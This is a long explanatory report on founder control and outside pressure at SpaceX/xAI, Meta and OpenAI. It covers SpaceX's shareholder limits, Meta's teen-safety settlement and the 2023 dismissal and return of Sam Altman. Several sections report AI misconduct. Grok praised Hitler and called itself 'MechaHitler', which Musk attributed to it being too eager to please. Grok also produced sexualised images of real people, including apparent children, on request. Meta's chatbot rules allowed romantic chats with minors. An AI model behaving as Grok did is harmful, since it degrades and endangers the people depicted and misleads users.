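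The limits on shareholder proposals are less clear. In its prospectus's risk warnings, SpaceX says a proposer must hold 3% of the voting shares for at least six months, and again puts the cost at $53 billion. Elsewhere, the prospectus gives the threshold as $1 million of stock or 3%. Many pension funds could meet the $1 million threshold, but hardly anyone could meet the 3% one.

The proposer must also ask holders of at least 67% of the votes for their support. Musk has 82%, so nobody can do this without asking him. On a plain reading, asking him alone would be enough, so the ownership threshold is the real obstacle. If the SEC abolishes the federal rule on proposals, SpaceX's investors will have only these terms to rely on.

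### The pension funds' objections and the case for the structure

On 9 June 2026, three days before trading began, the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include pension funds for more than 15 million people, wrote to Musk and the board. Its letter, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), asked for one vote per share or, failing that, for the extra votes to end within seven years unless each class of shareholders agreed to extend them. It also asked SpaceX to drop the arbitration clause, the bans on class actions and jury trials, and the 3% thresholds.

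The Council objected to the combination of terms, though it acknowledged that founder-led companies can create a great deal of value and did not doubt that SpaceX could raise money. Investors who cannot outvote a founder can normally still make a proposal or go to court, but SpaceX had restricted those options too. The pension officials whose letter Fortune reported made a similar complaint, that shareholders would bear most of the financial risk while Musk could silence them.

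SpaceX kept the two share classes and Musk's 82.4% after the letter, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026), a blogger's guide to the final prospectus.

The usual defence of extra votes, according to Fortune (2026), is that they let founders concentrate on a long-term vision. This defence applies better to SpaceX than to most companies, since few shareholders would wait patiently for it to build a city on Mars. SpaceX tells investors that it may fund long-term projects even when others would pay off sooner. It also argues that its takeover defences would give it more power to negotiate with a bidder, and that hearing disputes in one Texas court would make the law more consistent.

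Defenders can also point out that nobody had to buy the shares. SpaceX disclosed the terms, and investors still paid $86 billion.

Long-term vision is a reasonable defence of Musk's voting power but a much weaker justification for the limits on lawsuits, because a company can pursue a distant goal and still let investors sue together when it misleads them. Buyers of SpaceX shares agreed to its bylaws, but people whom Grok harms never did, and the bylaws leave them with fewer shareholders who could press their complaint.

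### What the listing brought into the open

SpaceX must now publish audited annual accounts and quarterly reports, which show how its AI business makes money. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in the second quarter of 2026 the AI business had revenue of $2.56 billion, more than three times that of a year earlier, and an operating loss of $1.26 billion. About $1.6 billion of the revenue came from new cloud services contracts. SpaceX's prospectus describes selling unused computing capacity to Anthropic under such agreements. A boycott of Grok by users or advertisers would therefore threaten less of the AI business than its total revenue suggests.

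Outsiders have reason to be a little cautious about SpaceX's financial figures. The company said before listing that it had found deficiencies in its financial controls, and its auditors do not have to report on those controls until its second annual report.

The company must also describe its main risks. In its prospectus, it disclosed an inquiry under European data-protection law into Grok's use of personal data, including children's. It also disclosed that the US Federal Trade Commission was asking how SpaceX's AI business and other companies had checked the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. It warned that Apple and Google could remove its apps from their stores, which Musk could not prevent with his votes.

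Swift (2026), in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, found that SpaceX's first quarterly report included legal costs over Grok's sexualised deepfake images. The $350 million covers probable losses from lawsuits across the whole group, so it doesn't measure the cost of Grok's failures alone.

These disclosures give critics facts that xAI could have withheld as a private company. They also protect SpaceX, because investors who have read about a risk can't easily claim that the company hid it. The disclosure rules don't require SpaceX to make Grok safer.

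Misleading investors is now riskier for the company. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, people who buy shares in an offering can recover losses caused by a serious misstatement in the registration documents, usually without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. But they must show that their shares came from that offering. The Council explains that this becomes practically impossible once older shares that the registration did not cover trade alongside the new ones.

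Companies commonly bar early investors from selling for 180 days after an IPO, which keeps the older shares off the market. SpaceX planned to let many of its early investors sell a fifth of their stock about two trading days after its first earnings report, which came out on 4 August. They could sell a further 7% on each of five dates up to late October. Anyone who bought SpaceX shares on the market after early August may therefore have little chance of using Section 11.

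In 2018 Musk settled with the SEC over his posts about taking Tesla private. He paid $20 million and had to step down as Tesla's chairman for three years. SpaceX's charter stops directors and ordinary shareholders from removing him, but it does not bind regulators or federal courts.

In March 2026, a jury in a federal court in California found that Musk had broken the law against misleading investors with two statements he made in 2022, while he was trying to buy Twitter. Former Twitter shareholders had brought the case as a class action. Musk has challenged the verdict. If courts uphold SpaceX's bylaws, its shareholders could not bring a similar case against him as a class action, before a jury, or in that court.

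### What dissenting shareholders can do at Meta and SpaceX

Zuckerberg and Musk can each win any ordinary shareholder vote, but Meta's other investors can make their disagreement much more visible than SpaceX's can. Anyone could work out from Meta's May 2026 vote counts how many of them wanted equal voting rights and how many still wanted Zuckerberg as a director. SpaceX's public shareholders may never produce comparable figures about Musk, because only Class B holders elect him. Class A holders can cast protest votes against three of the eight directors.

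Meta and SpaceX differ at least as much in how shareholders can sue. A class action has already delayed Meta's non-voting shares. SpaceX's bylaws would stop similar plaintiffs from suing as a class, and the company could refuse to let them combine their cases. Each could sue alone in the Texas Business Court, or they could try to gather shareholders who together own 3% of the company to bring a derivative suit.

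Shareholders can sell at either company, and some of SpaceX's already have. SpaceX's shares fell by as much as 11% after its first earnings report, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. The broker XTB put them at about $116 in after-hours trading in early August, below the $135 offering price and less than half their peak.

A falling share price costs Musk a great deal on paper and makes the market-value targets in his pay awards harder to reach. It also makes new stock a more expensive way to raise money. SpaceX spent $18.4 billion on equipment and other long-term investments in the second quarter, according to XTB. At that rate, the proceeds of the offering would last less than five quarters if the company had no other cash. But it can also borrow, and it issued $25 billion of bonds in the same quarter.

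Investors may eventually be able to set conditions for providing more money. They would ask for safety changes to Grok only if they cared about its safety, and the August fall followed a report on SpaceX's earnings.

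## What made Meta and xAI change course when critics could not outvote the founder

Meta and xAI have both changed their products after public criticism, although no critic could outvote Zuckerberg or Musk. The changes took anywhere from hours to about seven years. All six episodes in the table ended in some concession, so they can show how pressure worked in those cases, but not how often it works.

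| Complaint | Who applied pressure | What the company did | Time from complaint to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to children on Facebook and Instagram | Investors from 2019, states from 2021, juries in 2026 | Accepted court-enforced limits on teenagers' use | About seven years, with smaller changes from 2024 |
| Misuse of Facebook users' data | Shareholders who sued Meta's leaders in 2018 | Settled for $190 million | About seven years |
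| Meta's chatbot rules on minors | Reuters, then a senator and state attorneys general | Deleted the rules, then restricted chats with teenagers | Days to weeks |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Users, the press and foreign governments | Removed posts and changed Grok's instructions | Hours to days |
| No safety report for Grok 4 | Researchers at rival laboratories | Published one | About six weeks |
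| Grok's sexualised images of real people | Governments and regulators | Restricted image editing, in two steps | About two weeks |

### Child safety at Meta before the trial

In 2019 Behar's shareholder group, As You Sow, filed its first proposal about child sexual abuse on Facebook. Behar writes that religious investors brought a sex trafficking survivor before Meta's annual meeting the next year. Her abuser had groomed her on Facebook from the age of 15. As You Sow also asked Meta to verify accounts, remove abuse images and stop running political ads containing known lies. Zuckerberg's votes apparently defeated the group's 2021 proposal.

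Critics had more success outside the annual meeting. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal Meta research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. The states investigated Meta after press reports of this kind, according to PBS, and sued on 24 October 2023. They accused Meta of designing features that drove compulsive use, misleading the public about the risks and illegally collecting data from children under 13.

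Meta changed its products while that case was going on. It introduced Teen Accounts in 2024, with automatic protections for teenagers and more control for parents. It added content filters in October 2025 and later extended the scheme to more countries and apps, after what Gizmodo describes as months of regulatory backlash and two major lawsuits. Because Meta launched Teen Accounts after the states had sued, they are weak evidence of what it would have done on its own, though the company cites them to show its longstanding efforts to protect young users.

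Meta also fought the suit at every stage. It failed to get most of the case dismissed in 2024 and failed to end it without a trial in June 2026. It then asked an appeal court for an emergency delay, which the California Attorney General says it did not get. Meta did not accept terms until it was already in front of a jury, although by then it had been negotiating with the states for more than two years, according to a joint court filing reported by PPC Land (2026).

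By then Meta had lost twice elsewhere. On 24 March 2026, after a trial of nearly seven weeks, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms (Newsday, 2026). The jury ordered it to pay $375 million. The state had wanted about $2.1 billion, but the jury did award the legal maximum of $5,000 per violation (Fox Business, *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators*, 2026), which implies 75,000 violations. Penalties that grow with each violation can become enormous for a company with billions of users, whatever its founder's share of the vote.

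A day later, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a woman who had used social media compulsively as a small child. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) puts Meta's share at 70%, or $4.2 million. This is a trivial sum for Meta, but thousands of other people had brought similar claims. Meta said it would appeal the New Mexico verdict and was confident in its record of protecting teenagers.

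The states' own trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026. It was expected to last until October, with Zuckerberg among the witnesses. Meta signed a settlement on 25 August, and the judge approved it the next day.

### What Meta agreed to pay

News reports valued the settlement at either $17.1 billion or $18 billion because Meta made two agreements. One, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, is worth up to $17.1 billion. The other gives Texas more than $1 billion, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains.

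Meta may never owe the full settlement. When it announced the deal, Meta (2026) put the total at about $18 billion but said about $5.3 billion of that depended on YouTube and TikTok. Both companies would have to introduce a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks. Each would also have to pay about $5.3 billion of its own, according to *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General over Alleged Harms* (Calvert, 2026). Half of Meta's conditional payment is tied to YouTube's payment and half to TikTok's.

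Meta's unconditional payments therefore total about $12.7 billion over ten years. Kerr County Lead gives a range of $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion for the multistate group alone. These figures are consistent if Texas's unconditional payment is around $0.6 billion and the rest of its money is also conditional. In November 2026, AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) still said Meta would "potentially" pay $18 billion.

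Meta pays in instalments, so the settlement costs it less than the headline figure. The company expected to record a legal expense of about $10 billion. It did not explain how it got from $12.7 billion to that amount, but ten equal yearly payments totalling $12.7 billion would be worth about $9.8 billion today at 5% interest. Brady (2026), in *Meta's $18 billion settlement won't be enough to escape its trust problem*, calculates that each yearly payment is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

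### What teenagers will notice

Users under 18 in the participating states now face a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, and a default block from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Direct messages are exempt. Meta must hide the number of likes from teenagers and offer them a feed that its recommendation systems have not personalised. It must also respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). An independent auditor will check compliance every year for five years and can take concerns to the states.

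If YouTube and TikTok join, the night-time block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and Meta will have to keep both restrictions for ten years instead of five. The daily limit will also fall to one hour, which Meta describes as one hour per app. On that wording, a teenager could still spend two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined.

Under the terms, the safeguards will take effect even if YouTube and TikTok refuse to join, although Behar claims otherwise. Rivals' participation affects only how strict some of the limits are and how long they last. Behar's argument about age checks is stronger, because a twelve-year-old who enters an adult's birth date may escape the limits, and Meta can then say it did its best. Meta promises better technology to find such accounts, but it also wants app stores to verify ages.

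Other critics thought the states had settled for too little. Florida stayed out of the deal because its attorney general did not consider it tough enough. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects that Meta still earns nearly all its money by selling advertisers access to people's attention, including young people's. The deal also leaves the suits by individuals and school districts unresolved.

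### Why Meta settled

James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, attributes Meta's settlement to the evidence emerging at the trial, a bill before California's legislature and the prospect of paying a large sum. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as saying that Zuckerberg "saw the hammer coming down". Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, presented the deal as a new standard for the industry.

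The timing supports Steyer. Meta had negotiated for two years without reaching an agreement, then signed one a week into the trial. It had warned that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, roughly the value of the company. That was a theoretical maximum, and New Mexico's jury had awarded less than a fifth of what the state wanted, but even a small chance of such a loss is worth paying to avoid. A full trial would also have put Zuckerberg on the stand to defend the company against whistleblowers and grieving parents, according to Brady, and his voting control could not excuse him from testifying.

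Meta's account is also partly true. Meta argues that teenagers who hit a limit on one app move to another, so a company that acts alone loses users and does little to protect teenagers. That would give any social media company a reason to wait, whoever controlled it. Meta has publicly urged YouTube and TikTok to sign up, although it would cost Meta another $5.3 billion if they did. It may think equal restrictions are worth that much, or it may doubt that the two companies will agree.

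Zuckerberg's votes clearly affected what happened to the investors' proposals, but their effect on the harm is much harder to establish. As You Sow campaigned mainly about sexual exploitation, false content and unverified accounts, while the states sued mostly over compulsive use, misleading statements and children's data. If Meta had done everything the 2020 proposal asked, it would still have had endless feeds and visible likes, and the states might well have sued anyway. Behar complains that the settlement ignores the platform's role in sex trafficking.

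### The chatbot rules that Meta deleted

In August 2025 Meta responded much faster to a complaint about its AI. On the 14th, Reuters revealed an internal document of more than 200 pages that set rules for Meta's chatbots and allowed them to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said the examples were wrong and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them, before the story was published. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after publication. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies about children's safety. Four days later, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers, or have inappropriate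 romantic conversations with them, and that it would limit which AI characters teenagers could use.

Meta took longer to make changes that would lose it many users. In October it announced controls that would let parents block their children's chats with AI characters. In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to those characters while it built a new version. The timing suggests the lawsuits had some influence, but Meta was also facing questions from federal regulators and had already been working on the parental controls.

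Meta corrected its rules in August because reporters had a document it could not defend in public, and removing the offending passages had almost no downside for the company. Neither investors nor Zuckerberg's votes played a part. The rules had passed Meta's internal reviews, and outsiders could object only because someone leaked them, so the episode does not show that Meta is good at catching such problems itself.

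### A privacy suit that Zuckerberg could not vote down

Shareholders who cannot win a vote may still be able to sue. A group of Meta investors did so after the public learned in 2018 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The Federal Trade Commission fined Meta $5 billion in 2019.

Meta investors brought a derivative suit in Delaware against Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and officers. They argued that the defendants had let Facebook violate a 2012 privacy order and should personally repay the resulting fine and other costs, a total of about $8 billion. The defendants denied wrongdoing. The trial opened on 16 July 2025, and the two sides settled the next day, before Zuckerberg testified. The settlement amount, $190 million, became public in November.

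This is a large sum for a derivative suit, but only about 2.4% of what the investors had asked for. The case took seven years, and none of the money was owed to the users whose data had leaked. Insurers commonly pay such settlements, so the amount is a poor guide to what any individual paid.

A founder with a majority of the votes can still end up in court over how he ran the company. The plaintiffs had to own some stock and persuade a judge, but they did not need the support of other shareholders. At SpaceX, shareholders would need to own 3% of the company before they could bring such a suit.

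Safety critics could also reuse the suit's legal argument. Courts defer to directors, but not when directors knowingly let a company break the law, and the 2012 order gave the plaintiffs specific legal duties to cite. The states' settlement now gives Meta more such duties. If Meta breached the settlement's limits on teenagers' accounts and its directors knowingly allowed it, shareholders could bring a similar case, using the auditor's reports as evidence.

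### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025 Grok, which answers users publicly on X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Two days earlier, xAI had instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within about a day of the outcry, the company withdrew that instruction, started deleting the posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. On 9 July a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content, and Poland's digital minister said he would report xAI to the European Commission.

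xAI apologised on 12 July. It blamed a change to the code around the model that had been live for about 16 hours and had led Grok to echo extremist posts by users. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please.

The speed of the correction shows that a founder with complete control can act at once when a product embarrasses him, without consulting a board or worrying that investors will punish him for it. But xAI had faced a similar problem two months earlier, when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change and promised extra checks and round-the-clock monitoring, but those measures did not prevent the July posts.

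The scandal also did little visible damage to xAI's business. On 14 July the US Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million, and similar contracts with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

### The missing safety report for Grok 4

xAI released its next model, Grok 4, on 9 July, the day after the posts. Leading AI companies usually publish a system card or model card with a major new model, describing how they tested it for dangerous abilities and behaviour. xAI published none. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this reckless, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's approach to safety completely irresponsible. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders could not check this, because they had no results to look at.

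On 20 August, six weeks after releasing Grok 4, xAI published a model card for it. The company also finished its risk management framework, a document on how it would measure and limit serious dangers, which it had promised for May.

The researchers' public criticism may have helped push xAI to publish, but they had no power over the company, and it had other reasons to act. It had made its promise about the framework to governments, and at the end of July it had said it would sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI models, just as new European rules were taking effect. No public evidence shows which of these mattered most.

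Companies without a controlling founder have also been late with safety documents. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google, whose founders hold a majority of the votes, took about three weeks to publish a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI was slower than Google and had less excuse than OpenAI, since it was presenting Grok 4 as the most capable model in the world.

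### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including around 23,000 that seemed to show children.

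Governments reacted before xAI changed much. On 2 January 2026, French ministers reported the images to prosecutors, and India gave X 72 hours to act. Ofcom, Britain's online services regulator, demanded an explanation on 5 January. On 9 January, X restricted Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this merely turned creating unlawful images into a premium service.

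Over the next few days Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, Ofcom opened a formal investigation, and California's attorney general announced another. On 14 January X said it would stop all users, including paying ones, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Musk said the same day that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. He had earlier accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship.

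X still made its second, stricter change within five days of the first. Countries could block the service and regulators could fine it, and Musk could not outvote them or wait for them to lose interest. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, after X had announced the fix. In early February, Reuters journalists found that Grok would still sometimes make sexualised images of people, even when the journalists told it that those people had not consented.

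Given the order of events, official pressure probably led to the January restrictions, although X never said so and may also have feared losing advertisers or its place in Apple's and Google's app stores. The episode did not test Musk's voting power, because xAI was private and no shareholder could force a public vote on Grok.

### Did founder control cause the delays?

Zuckerberg had the same power over Meta when it deleted its chatbot rules within days as when it spent years fighting the states. Musk's power also varied little between Grok's episodes. Their power therefore cannot explain most of the difference in speed, and the most plausible explanation is the cost of each change. Deleting a few passages or an instruction costs almost nothing. Sending teenagers away after two hours reduces the number of ads Meta can show, and accepting responsibility for past harm would have invited thousands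 more claims.

Founder control could still have slowed every one of these responses. A good test would need a social media company of similar size that had ordinary voting rights and faced the same accusations, but there is no good match. Alphabet, which owns YouTube, also has controlling founders, and the founders of Snap, which makes Snapchat, hold nearly all of its votes.

The tobacco industry, to which several commentators compared Meta in August, is an imperfect comparison. Researchers published strong evidence in 1950 that smoking caused lung cancer, but the largest American cigarette makers did not settle with the states until 1998. Philip Morris, the biggest of them, had no founder with extra votes. It still resisted for decades because cigarettes were so profitable, and its shareholders put little pressure on it to stop.

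The best argument that control mattered at Meta is that it may have protected Zuckerberg's job. After two lost jury trials and a settlement of this size, an ordinary company's board might have replaced its chief executive, and a chief executive who feared this might have settled sooner. But about four-fifths of Meta's outside shareholders voted to keep Zuckerberg as a director in May 2026, two months after the verdicts, so they probably would not have removed him even if they could.

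Zuckerberg also bears more of the cost than most chief executives. He owns about 13.4% of Meta's stock, so his share of the committed $12.7 billion is about $1.7 billion before tax, while a hired manager with a thousandth of the company would lose about $13 million. This gave him a financial reason to avoid lawsuits, whether or not anyone could dismiss him. It was evidently not enough to make him limit teenagers' use earlier, perhaps because he also received 13.4% of the profits from that use.

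## The nonprofit board that fired Sam Altman in 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had none of the voting power that protects Zuckerberg and Musk. In November 2023, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed him. He returned to the job within five days, and three of the four then left the board. No board at the other three companies has dismissed its chief executive, so this is the only test of whether directors with the legal power to dismiss one can make the dismissal last.

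### A chief executive with no votes of his own

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit company, which the nonprofit still controls, to raise capital. Investors and employees could own stakes in the company, but the nonprofit's board governed everything OpenAI did, as OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced Altman's dismissal.

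As directors of a charity, the board's members had no duty to maximise investors' returns. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in Musk's suit against OpenAI that a nonprofit's board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the trial produced sworn accounts of Altman's firing from most of the people involved.

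OpenAI also capped investors' profits until a restructuring in October 2025 gave them direct equity stakes. Under terms agreed in 2023, Microsoft could receive up to $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, about seven times its money, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). OpenAI would have had to earn $275 billion to pay everyone's maximum, and any further profit was to go to the nonprofit. The cap was to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in less than four years. Despite its large financial stake, Microsoft had no vote on who ran OpenAI.

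The board had six members in November 2023. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no OpenAI equity: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Any four directors could dismiss Altman, and no shareholder could overrule them, so on paper he was the least protected of the four companies' leaders.

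### How the board found a majority

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. In his deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), he confirmed that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Three directors left during 2023, which cut the board from nine members to six. Sutskever and the three independent directors then had a majority, though they would have been one vote short on the old board.

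At the request of the three independent directors, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it to them by disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman, who he thought would find a way to end the discussions.

Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not check her accounts with several of the other people involved. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he said it had not occurred to him.

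### From the dismissal to the return

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid" with it, which had hindered its work. It made Murati interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as a director but wanted him to stay as president. He resigned that day, and three other employees followed (SiliconANGLE, *AI coup*, 2023). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had no warning (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

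By Saturday, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company that could hire OpenAI's staff. That day or the next, OpenAI's directors spoke to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled being very unhappy about the idea, while the other directors were much more open to it. The talks ended almost at once, after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

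On Sunday Altman returned to the office and posted a photograph of himself wearing a guest pass (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Murati was trying to bring him back, but the board refused and replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employee who wanted to join them, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

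On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit if the board did not reinstate Altman, Fortune (2023) reported. They called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. He later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

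The directors held out for another day. Shear, whom they had just appointed, threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Late on 21 November, California time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Larry Summers. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats.

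### Why the dismissal did not last

Nobody overruled the directors, and they could legally have kept their seats and refused to take Altman back. WilmerHale, a law firm that the new board hired to review the events, found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, according to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024. Their replacement also followed the rules, since the outgoing board technically appointed the new one, as Taylor testified.

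The dismissal could last only if employees kept working under someone else and Microsoft kept providing money and computing power. Neither answered to the board as Altman did, and the directors had not prepared either for the change. WilmerHale found that the directors did not expect to destabilise the company, and Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

The board's public statement gave no example of what Altman had concealed. Nadella asked the directors for details but got no clear answer, and he later called the affair "amateur city". The directors may have thought secrecy was necessary, because so much of the evidence came from Murati that publishing it could have exposed her. But they also had little evidence that could withstand scrutiny. WilmerHale found that they had acted without a full inquiry and had not given Altman a chance to respond.

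The directors also lacked a successor the staff would accept. Murati shared some of their concerns. In testimony for the 2026 trial, she said that Altman was "creating chaos" and told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). But she had apparently never agreed to lead OpenAI through a fight over his dismissal. In June 2026 she said she had wanted him back because the company might otherwise have fallen apart, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026, *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免*). The article also reports Toner's less generous view, that Murati was waiting to see which side would win without realising that her own support would decide it.

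A pending share sale also made it harder for employees to accept a new leader, because even those who agreed with the board could lose a lot of money by supporting it. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, but they had not yet paid. Fortune (2023) considered the deal almost certain to fail without Altman. Thrive was going ahead on the assumption that he would return, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

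Some who signed may never have wanted to work for Microsoft. A former employee later called the threat "sort of a bluff", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. But Microsoft's offer made the threat believable, because people who resigned would not have to find a job or start a company on their own. Toner testified that this gave Altman far more leverage to demand reinstatement.

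The offer also changed what the directors would achieve by holding firm. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered, according to Sutskever, that this would be consistent with the mission. A charity's director can reasonably hold that view if the alternative is a company developing dangerous technology under a leader it cannot trust. That view is much harder to defend if the same researchers are about to continue their work at Microsoft, where no charity has authority over them. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission.

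Microsoft could tolerate a breakdown better than the board could. It already had rights to OpenAI's technology, and Nadella testified that Microsoft would still have had a stake in the AI if OpenAI had collapsed. He acknowledged that he then vetoed some proposed directors and approved others, although Microsoft had no legal right to choose any.

### Whether safety was the reason

WilmerHale attributed the directors' decision to a loss of trust. It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances, and the directors never said that Altman had released a dangerous product. Toner similarly testified to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, with no single cause.

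But some of the statements they distrusted were about safety. On a podcast in May 2024, Toner accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes (Fortune, 2024). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises a similar story from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, in which Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

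Murati testified that Altman had also incorrectly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip internal safety review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Sutskever's memo included a similar dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, but he conceded in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

WilmerHale's finding and the directors' accounts can both be true. Directors who have no complaint about any particular model may still decide they cannot oversee safety if the chief executive misreports which checks were done. McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman said, when the stakes for AI safety were about to get a lot higher.

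There is little sign that public criticism contributed to Altman's dismissal. The complaints that led to the vote came from two of his most senior colleagues. In October 2023, a month before the dismissal, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. If she had left and not been replaced, Altman's opponents would still have had a majority, with three of the five votes. If an ally of Altman had replaced her, they would have had only three of six.

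### Was the board right?

One view is that the directors were right about Altman but removed him badly. Musk's lawyer told Altman in court that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he had misled or deceived them. Altman disagreed and said he believed he was honest and trustworthy. Four witnesses make a serious case, but their evidence overlaps because Sutskever's memo relied heavily on Murati. Both now run rival AI companies. However, Sutskever also had a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), so he stood to lose if his testimony damaged the company. He called the removal process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

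Neither WilmerHale's review nor the staff letter is strong evidence for Altman's defenders, who can argue that the board made a mistake and that the staff and investors corrected it. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but a board can be entitled to dismiss someone without being obliged to. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, although Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. The staff letter is poor evidence about Altman's honesty because most of the people who signed it cannot have seen the memo, and many had money at stake.

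A more pessimistic explanation is that no charity could have controlled a company that needed so much outside capital. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* blames the "force of raw money power" for the board's collapse. Microsoft's offer and the share sale support this explanation, but Microsoft's power that weekend depended on OpenAI's employees. Nadella said he made the offer because they were already planning to leave. If most of them had accepted Murati or Shear as interim CEO, he would have had few people to hire.

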